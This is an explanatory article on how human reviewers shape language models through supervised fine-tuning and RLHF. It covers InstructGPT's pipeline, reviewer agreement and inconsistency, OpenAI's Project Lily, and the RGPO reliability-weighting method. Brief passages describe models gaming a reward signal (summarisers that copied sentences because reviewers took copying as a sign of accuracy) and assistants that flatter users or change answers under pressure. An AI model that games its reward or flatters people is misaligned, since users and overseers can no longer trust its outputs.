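# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and fine-tuning on annotated data: how human reviewers shape language-model responses

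## From predicting text to answering requests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its output. Developers of language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other assistants, combine it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce answers that people wrote or edited. Both methods follow pretraining, the much longer phase in which the model learns to predict text. Developers pay reviewers, also called labelers, annotators or raters, to write, rank, rate or criticise responses. The reviewers' work affects how an assistant words its answers, how much confidence it expresses and how often it is right.

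### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build a response. During pretraining, developers run the model over web pages, books, code and other documents, and after each prediction they adjust it to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which is very good at predicting how a document continues.

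A request is also the start of a document, and an answer is only one of the things that might follow it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what purpose a certain list in it served. GPT-3 produced four options lettered A to D, and no answer. As a prediction this is quite sensible. Plenty of pages that contain a snippet of code and a question about it are exams, and in an exam the options come next. Nothing in pretraining marks the helpful continuation as the wanted one. On this prompt GPT-3 did answer about half the time, so the behaviour is a matter of probability and not an inability. (The researchers chose their prompts to make the point, though they did not choose among the outputs.)

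Later and larger base models still do this. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, also names Bush, but it then gives his dates in office and stops.

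Users can work around the problem by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is the answer they want, for instance by putting a few questions with good answers before their own. This takes some skill. To make their comparisons with GPT-3 fair, two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best such prefix.

### The standard sequence

After pretraining, three more training steps make such prefixes unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues reported numbers for each step in training InstructGPT, a family of models built from GPT-3.

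In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, reviewers receive prompts and write the responses they would want to see, called demonstrations. OpenAI had about 13,000 prompts for this step. Reviewers wrote some of the prompts because customers of the base model seldom phrased their input as instructions. The model is then trained to predict one token at a time, as in pretraining, but on requests followed by good answers. After enough training, it is likely to continue a request with an answer.

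*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of imitation: the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the less expected of two synonyms. A person who reads both responses sees the difference at once, so in the next step reviewers compare responses instead of writing them. The SFT model produces several responses to one prompt, and a reviewer judges which is better. Each judgement is a preference comparison. InstructGPT's reviewers ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and any response and returns a score that predicts the reviewers' choices.

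In the last step, reinforcement learning, no reviewer needs to read the responses. The language model, now called the "policy", responds to further prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A fixed copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model, since the scores mean little for kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data.

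A reviewer's judgement can therefore shape the finished assistant in two ways. The model may have learned to imitate responses the reviewer wrote, or training may have pushed it towards responses that a second model predicted the reviewer would pick. In the second case, both the reviewer's judgement and the prediction can be wrong.

Developers usually repeat these steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production systems as a continuing process in which preference data, safety policies and reward models all keep changing.

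The method predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players towards goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this was enough for the backflip, and people judged under 1% of the system's interactions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they could make the model continue a text in a more cheerful or more vivid style. With 60,000 comparisons on summaries, they got what they call "smart copiers", models that lifted whole sentences from the source. Their instructions told reviewers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying,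 and some reviewers seem to have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues later used larger models and worked much more closely with their reviewers, and people preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues then moved beyond single tasks and trained on whatever requests OpenAI's customers typed, with the help of about 40 contractors.

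### The sequence in 2025 and 2026

Training recipes have since grown longer and more varied. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Many also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the response, for example by running tests on code or comparing the final answer in a maths problem with the known one.

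*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by four rounds of reinforcement learning, the first three almost entirely on checkable problems and the last a short RLHF phase for chat. Other developers leave RLHF out. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can check the answer to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning, so a reward model would only add noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, reports that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning altogether.

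Even recipes that keep an RLHF stage may not collect new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used a reward model that somebody else had published, and took prompts from a public set of human comparisons without training the policy on the comparisons themselves. Lambert notes that much of today's "human" feedback comes from AI systems. These recipes now use human preference for work that no program can check, such as tone, chat and open-ended requests. However, developers chose which recipes to publish, and the proportions may differ in the largest commercial models.

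The later stages of training have also come to take a larger share of the computation. OpenAI spent 3,640 petaflop/s-days on pretraining GPT-3, then 4.9 on the SFT of its largest InstructGPT model and 60 on the reinforcement learning, or about 2% of the pretraining total. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives this as a reason to think that the later stages mostly "unlock" abilities the base model already had. For Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, Lambert reports about 28 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors. Based on the pretraining times in *Olmo 3*, that is roughly 15% of the processor-days of the main pretraining run, though this is a crude measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert still describes post-training (everything after pretraining) as drawing out what the base model contains, but rejects the view that it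 only changes style. By 2026 he considered it an open question whether long reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

### Contextual accuracy, reliability and consistency

People who ask whether human feedback makes models "better" or "more accurate" tend to run together properties that need separate tests.

**Contextual accuracy** is how well a response fits the request and the material supplied with it. Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease that requires three months' notice and asks how much notice to give. If the model replies "one month, as is usual", the response is contextually inaccurate, even if one month is usual. Stiennon and colleagues measured part of this by having reviewers rate how far the statements in a summary appear in the original post. Ouyang and colleagues had reviewers mark whether a response followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, and whether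 it made things up in tasks where all the information should come from the prompt.

**Reliability** is how far a reader can depend on a response's claims about the world. It covers how often those claims are true and also calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 falsely replied that the ball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors before it mentioned the pumpkin's destruction. This second reply is poorly calibrated because it expresses too little confidence. The researchers suspect that their own instructions caused this, since they had told reviewers to reward expressions of uncertainty.

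**Consistency** means giving equivalent answers when someone repeats a question, rewords it or challenges the answer without new evidence. A model that gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, then switches to 1934 when the user types "are you sure?", is inconsistent whichever date is correct. Testing for consistency requires at least two responses, but none of the twelve things that InstructGPT's reviewers recorded about a response involved comparing it with another answer to the same question.

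A model can be consistent or contextually accurate and still be wrong. A faithful summary of a mistaken article, for example, is contextually accurate but repeats the article's mistake. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot test in which four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Under all five wordings of the question, each model identified at most 16% of the AI-written messages, so the models were fairly consistent, at least in aggregate, but wrong about most of those messages.

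### Tracing an effect to a stage

If an assistant hedges more than its base model, the cause could be the training on demonstrations, the training on comparisons, or perhaps several rounds of reinforcement learning. To find out what one stage does, researchers give the same prompts to the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after that stage, then compare the responses. Comparing a base model with its released chat version shows only the combined effect of all the stages.

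Most of InstructGPT's best-known results reflect the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. On tasks that should draw only on the prompt, the rate of made-up information was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, and reviewers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Both results are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The comparison with the SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time, bears more directly on that effect. Subtracting win rates does not give each stage's share of the improvement. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with a good prefix only 71% of the time, less often than it beat the SFT model, even though the same paper ranks the SFT model above prefixed GPT-3.

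Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can also mislead. The later checkpoint has had more training, so *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), a study of models that also take images, compares SFT followed by DPO with SFT followed by more SFT. DPO kept its advantage. A stage's effect may also depend on earlier stages, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) runs five different paths, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) starts earlier, training copies of one pretraining checkpoint in three ways: reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions.

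Even a clean comparison doesn't show why the stage mattered. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, people preferred a small feedback-trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. But training on feedback also made summaries longer. At the larger size that they trained both with SFT alone and with feedback, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two models.

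Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the last part of Olmo 3's base training. A 2025 "base model" may therefore have seen many requests with answers before its official supervised fine-tuning begins, and comparing the model before and after that stage will understate the effect of such data.

Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training, on average, made their answers worse at distinguishing human from AI text. Two of the models had published checkpoints for every stage, and in those the change appeared during SFT, before any preference training. Someone with only the base and final versions might well have attributed it to RLHF. On a different task, judging whether statements containing "not" are true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong, so a finding about one kind of judgement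 may not apply to another.

Such work depends on developers publishing intermediate checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoints it could use, chiefly from the OLMo and Tülu families and Zephyr, and none exceeds 32 billion parameters. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that even when the checkpoints exist, researchers seldom make their headline comparison between the SFT model and the same model after reinforcement learning. When a developer releases only the final version of a commercial assistant, outsiders can usually determine only the overall effect of post-training.

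## Who the reviewers are, what they are asked, and how far they agree

In a preference comparison, a contractor first reads a request that somebody else wrote. Developers publish little about this work. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that by 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods for collecting them. InstructGPT is still a common reference point because Ouyang and colleagues published much of what they told their reviewers, along with screenshots of the software.

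### From prompt to ranking

The reviewer first works out what the user wanted. This is easy when the prompt states the task, such as summarizing a news article. Other prompts only imply it, for example by giving several film reviews, each followed by a verdict, and then one more review without a verdict. OpenAI asked reviewers to do their best and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Reviewers marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous. Because reviewers did not write the prompt and cannot see where the response will appear, they may guess wrong and rank a response lower for failing to do something the user never wanted.

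Next, the reviewer reads each response, gives it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answers eleven yes-or-no questions about whether it:

- fails to follow the correct instruction, or satisfies a constraint in the instruction
- invents information in a task that should draw only on the prompt
- would be inappropriate from a customer assistant
- contains sexual or violent content, denigrates a protected group, gives harmful advice, or encourages (or fails to discourage) violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
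- expresses an opinion or a moral judgement

Reviewers seem to have had no separate flag for false claims about the world. For a time they also marked responses as "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped this because it required too much guessing about how people would use the responses.

Finally, the reviewer ranks all the responses, tying any that are about equally good. The reward model learns only from this ranking. The researchers could see from the scores and flags what kinds of mistake each model made, but an invented fact reduced a response's reward only if it led the reviewer to rank the response lower.

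### Choosing, ranking, rating and criticising

Suppose a response contains a good recipe with the wrong oven temperature. A reviewer choosing between this response and a vague one may well prefer the recipe, and that choice doesn't record the error. On a 1-to-7 scale the reviewer might give it a 5, which shows that something is wrong but not what. A flag for factual errors would identify the kind of mistake, and a written criticism could give the right temperature.

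Most developers still train on choices or rankings. One ranking yields many comparisons, but a reviewer who misreads the prompt may get all of them wrong. Some developers also ask reviewers how much better the preferred response is. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Anthropic then reduced each rating to a win or loss for training, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

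A reviewer's choice is also relative. If both responses are wrong, the reviewer picks the less bad one. A model can still learn something useful from this, but the comparison is not evidence that the chosen response is correct.

Ratings, unlike choices, can show that every response is poor, since a reviewer can give them all a 2. However, two reviewers who like a response equally may rate it differently, and ratings can even conflict with choices. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments going back to 1971 in which people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher. A developer who has only ratings can create comparisons by pairing the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one, but the same reviewers might not have chosen the top-rated response.

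Written criticism carries the most information but is the most complicated to collect and use in training. The thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a chat application is at the other extreme. It costs the developer almost nothing, but users do not compare responses or explain their ratings.

### Recruitment and instructions

OpenAI found InstructGPT's reviewers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. To choose about 40 of them, Ouyang and colleagues tested how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also marked candidates' answers to delicate prompts, aiming for an average of 6 out of 7. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The ranking test probably made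 the reviewers' preferences more like the researchers', because candidates who ranked responses differently were less likely to get the job.

Nineteen reviewers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a university degree. They were mostly happy with the work. All 19 agreed that the instructions were clear, and 17 that the pay was fair.

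The instructions defined a good response as helpful, truthful and harmless. In one of their examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and a truthful response rejects the premise rather than saying that the reason is unclear. Because these aims can conflict, OpenAI asked reviewers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. Even there, reviewers could prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

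As a result, a useful answer with a false detail could win a comparison in the training data and lose the same comparison in the evaluation. The researchers explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request. InstructGPT therefore achieved its good results in the final evaluation after training on comparisons that followed a different order of priorities. The experiment does not show how much more truthful the model would have become if reviewers had put truthfulness first throughout.

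Developers who buy preference data from a vendor go through a longer version of this process. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then adjust them as the data arrives, and the buyer expects to throw away more data from the early batches than from later ones. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the results openly, which may help explain why so little of this data is public.

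### Project Lily

OpenAI now uses a much larger group of reviewers for similar work on ChatGPT. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise responses to real users' prompts. The contractors sometimes see the whole conversation. Cox drew on leaked internal documents, which show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

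According to *Inside Project Lily*, IBTimes Australia's article on the 404 Media investigation, a reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of the response and rates each from 1 to 7. The reviewer also sees a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT. InstructGPT's reviewers had no such context and had to infer the user's intention from the prompt.

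Many of the targets concern style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists "AI-speak", patronising tones, emojis and flattery among the things reviewers look for. ChatGPT can say that it found some information, but must not claim to be a chef or to know how an experience feels. Reviewers reportedly earn over $50 an hour. One called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If so, two reviewers who worked in different weeks may have applied different rules, and some of their disagreements would come from OpenAI's instructions rather than their own preferences.

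Tom's Hardware reports that reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that at least one other team probably does that. IBTimes Australia describes the ratings and style targets but does not mention any fact-checking. If Tom's Hardware is right, Lily's ratings cover part of contextual accuracy, because reviewers judge whether a response answers the question, but very little of reliability. A false answer in plain, professional prose could get a high rating unless the reviewer noticed the error.

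The project also raises a privacy problem, since people tell ChatGPT intimate things and may not expect a contractor to read them. OpenAI replied that software removes names, addresses and similar details before reviewers see a chat, and that reviewers don't see usernames. It acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. IBTimes Australia reports that Free, Plus and Pro users can stop their chats from being used to improve models, though this does not cover earlier conversations. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a page on its site that mentions that people review chats to improve its models.

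### What an agreement rate can show

InstructGPT's training reviewers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues also hired "held-out" reviewers from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, and these agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider both rates quite high for such a complex task. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier summarisation project, pairs of researchers had agreed 73% of the time. Because the unscreened group agreed slightly more than the screened one, it's hard to attribute the agreement to the screening test.

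Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time, so 72.6% is well above chance but far from unanimity. Very different situations could produce this rate (the following arithmetic ignores ties):

- **Carelessness.** Every comparison has a better response, and each reviewer independently finds it with probability p. Two reviewers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. Each reviewer would then be wrong in about one comparison in six.
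- **Real disagreement.** Nobody makes mistakes, but on every comparison 84% of reviewers firmly prefer one response and 16% firmly prefer the other. The formula is the same, and so is the agreement rate.
- **Unstable preferences.** About 45% of comparisons are obvious and everyone agrees on them. On the other 55% nobody has a settled view, so reviewers in effect pick at random and agree half the time.

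In the first case, a developer should look for more careful reviewers or collect more votes. In the second, more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the minority's size. In the third, more than half of the comparisons may contain no preference to learn. Real data surely contains a mixture of the three, and a developer cannot work out the proportions from the agreement rate alone.

Asking the same reviewer the same question twice would help explain why reviewers disagree. People with firm preferences repeat their choices even when everyone else disagrees with them. Careless reviewers make mistakes on easy comparisons as well as hard ones, while people without a settled view change their answers mainly when neither response is obviously better. But to save money, OpenAI had only one reviewer label most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so nobody could tell whether a second reviewer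 would have agreed on those.

### Reviewers who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of self-contradiction in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rate chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

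The rate for PRISM is less clear. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) are inconsistent. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold on 43,933 pairs and finds that 55% are inconsistent. The paper also reports a rate of 56% for the median PRISM reviewer, so the actual rate may be higher than 20%.

Some of the contradictions are hard to defend. One PRISM reviewer gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and sorted them by likely cause:

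- In 25 cases they saw no plausible basis for any preference, as with the greeting. Survey researchers call such answers "non-attitudes".
- In 14 cases the reviewer could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced one day and evasive the next.
- In four cases the reviewer had probably misread something. One gave a response that merely repeated the prompt a 47 and, on another occasion, a 1.
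- In the remaining case the reviewer seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

The researchers acknowledge that the sorting involved a lot of interpretation. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how often people rate identical responses consistently. An erratic score for a greeting may also do little harm, since few people have values at stake in it.

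Wording also affected the ratings. Of the seven PluriHarms pairs that the researchers examined closely, one researcher classed three as the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a reviewer's ratings of the two versions in these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One reviewer rated one version of a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and the other at 0. However, the whole group rated the first version about 15 points more harmful on average. It mentions "ignoring alarms" where the other mentions suppressing shutdown mechanisms, so some reviewers may have seen a real difference between the two.

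These are ratings, but many developers train on reviewers' choices between responses. A reviewer whose scores drift by 20 points from week to week might still prefer the same response every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier, and that reviewers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned about value judgements, such as those about harmfulness, political neutrality or the right tone for emotional support.

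### What happens when inconsistent reviewers are removed

To test the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues used a broader measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings within a theme vary about as much as a random set, and a lower ratio means they are more uniform.

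People below the median ratio rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. The researchers then repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority view, with a score of 50 as the cutoff between harmful and harmless. They report that filtering out the high-inconsistency reviewers flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. It does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure, which therefore needs some caution.

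Flipping a label does not necessarily correct it. The measure is also flawed because prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts about privacy from serious ones will have varied ratings and a high ratio, while someone who rates every such prompt 100 will have a ratio of zero. The second person would look stricter and more consistent, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

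Their results are evidence against blaming the inconsistency on a few bad reviewers. It varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of very inconsistent reviewers. Age, sex, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of it, and the theme affected it more than the person did. Inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

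They propose building repeated items into ordinary data collection. In their example, five reviewers each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. The repeats would identify reviewers who answer almost at random, but they would not reveal that one reviewer takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since both may apply their own meaning consistently.

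### Weighting reviewers by reliability

A developer with several votes per comparison can also keep every vote but trust some reviewers more. The standard approach trains on the majority choice at full strength, so a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

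RGPO assumes that each comparison has a hidden true result: A is better, B is better, or they tie. For each reviewer, it estimates a table of probabilities, such as how often this person votes for A when B is truly better. The algorithm starts with a guess, then repeatedly uses the current tables to calculate how probable each result is and uses those probabilities to update the tables, until the numbers stop changing. A reviewer's reliability is their probability of voting for the true result, averaged across the three possible results.

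Weighting votes by each reviewer's accuracy can overturn a majority. For example, two reviewers who are each right 60% of the time might vote for response A, while a third who is right 90% of the time votes for response B. If ties are excluded and A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, the relative weight is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 for B, so B has an 80% probability of being the better response.

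RGPO drops the comparisons it classes as ties and weights each of the others by how much reliable reviewers agree. It calculates an agreement score s, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity, and converts it to a weight of ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how fast the weight rises with s. With λ at 1 and five equally reliable reviewers, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51, so contested comparisons still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

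Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two small models from 2024, using helpfulness judgements from two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They compared training methods with and without RGPO, including DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows how often each model's responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length.

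| Dataset and method | Llama 3 8B, standard | Llama 3 8B, with RGPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, standard | Qwen 2.5 7B, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.28% | – | 49.12% | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55% | 38.30% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45% | 63.29% | 73.09% | 80.05% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78% | 31.82% | 44.34% | 46.42% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62% | 40.32% | 31.01% | 38.46% |

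RGPO helped in every row, though often by only one to three points. The largest gains came where standard training had gone badly. On HelpSteer2, both standard methods left both models worse than before, and Qwen stayed below its starting point even with RGPO. Results were more mixed on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, where Qwen's win rate with DPO on MultiPref fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. A language model judges the responses in both benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the people who supplied the votes would have preferred the new responses.

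Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better training comparisons rather than from the weights. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the weights alone gave a win rate of 35.77%, barely above standard DPO, while the new labels alone gave 37.48% and the full method gave 38.30%. The new labels raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. RGPO leaves out ties, so it excludes nearly a third of the data.

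### Whose preferences count

RGPO treats reviewers as reliable when they agree with a consensus that the algorithm infers from all the votes. A reviewer with a firm minority taste can therefore look the same as one who makes mistakes. If someone opposes the consensus often enough, the algorithm reverses their votes, so a vote for A from a reviewer it estimates to be right only 10% of the time becomes evidence for B. An expert who notices a factual error is also rated less reliable unless enough other reviewers notice it too.

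In other respects RGPO may override minority preferences less than a plain majority vote does. A comparison that splits reviewers may become a tie and drop out, or get a lower weight, so the model learns the majority's preference less strongly, though it does not learn the minority's either. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean the inferred result as the single correct answer, but overall win rates for helpfulness cannot show which reviewers' preferences the method favours. Low reliability scores also sometimes reflect a lack of data, since many of the lowest-scoring people in MultiPref had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

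Filtering reviewers by consistency carries a related risk, because it may remove a legitimate point of view. In PluriHarms, it would not single out any demographic group that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, but it would remove people who tend to see less harm.

Even with perfect weighting, a developer learns only the preferences of the people it hired, and those people work to instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and of the customers whose prompts they used. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Reviewers who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. Reward models trained on four fifths of the reviewers predicted the remaining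 fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the reviewers they had learned from. Preferences seem to carry over from one contractor to another, but these contractors came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about users who differ from them.

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective preferences and values. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that where a text mainly affects a minority group, developers might give reviewers from that group more weight, which is nearly the opposite of weighting reviewers by reliability. They also suggest models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, though they admit that no model can satisfy everyone at once. To do either, a developer needs several judgements of the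 same responses and a record of who made them. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one reviewer each. HelpSteer2 contains no reviewer identities, so Huang and colleagues had to treat each position in its list of ratings as if it were a person.

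## Fine-tuning on answers written by people

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so that the model can write responses worth comparing before reviewers compare them. The calculation behind SFT is simple, but SFT can teach a model to state things it has no information about, even when every human-written answer it trains on is true.

### The loss on a demonstration

Call the prompt x and the demonstration's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the person actually wrote, summed over the answer:

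L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the demonstration has three tokens: "Canberra", a full stop and a marker that ends the response. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, they add 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 to the loss, for a total of 1.02, or 0.34 per token. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.9, the total loss falls to 0.43.

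Each training step raises the model's score for the token in the written answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The increase is therefore proportional to 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9, and to 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. The least probable tokens get the largest increases, and these tokens include names, dates and figures the model has never learned.

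The sum covers only the answer's tokens. Developers could include the prompt's tokens too, as in pretraining, but they usually leave them out because the user will supply the prompt and the model doesn't need to learn to produce it. Prompts can also be much longer than answers. If a demonstration summarises a 2,000-token article in 100 tokens, including the prompt would mean that about 95% of the terms in the sum came from the article. The model still receives the prompt as input, and its answer depends on it.

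### Sixteen epochs at OpenAI

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 epochs, or passes through its roughly 13,000 demonstrations. The validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training, stopped improving after one epoch and then got worse. This normally means that a model is memorising its examples and training should stop. But reviewers' ratings of the responses and the reward model's scores kept improving, so the researchers continued training and picked the final version by its reward-model score.

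The loss on held-out answers can get worse while the responses get better. Suppose half of all good answers to a question begin with "Yes" and half with "Certainly". A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on the first token, whichever the writer chose. After more epochs, the model might give "Yes" 0.99 and "Certainly" 0.01. Its loss is now 0.01 on half of the held-out answers and 4.61 on the other half, an average of 2.31. The loss has more than tripled, but a user who gets an answer beginning with "Yes" is no worse off.

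So the validation loss measures how well a model predicts one writer's exact words, which is only loosely related to quality. It can also miss serious errors, since a wrong dose in a 200-token answer about a medicine may affect only one of the 200 terms in the sum. Ratings can miss errors too, because reviewers don't check every fact, so a model could become less accurate over 16 epochs while its ratings rose. InstructGPT's results don't show whether this happened.

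The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which rewrite standard language-processing tasks as instructions. Reviewers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the SFT model's about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27% of the time. The researchers point out that such collections favour tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

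### Format or knowledge

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their evidence was LIMA, a capable assistant they fine-tuned on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

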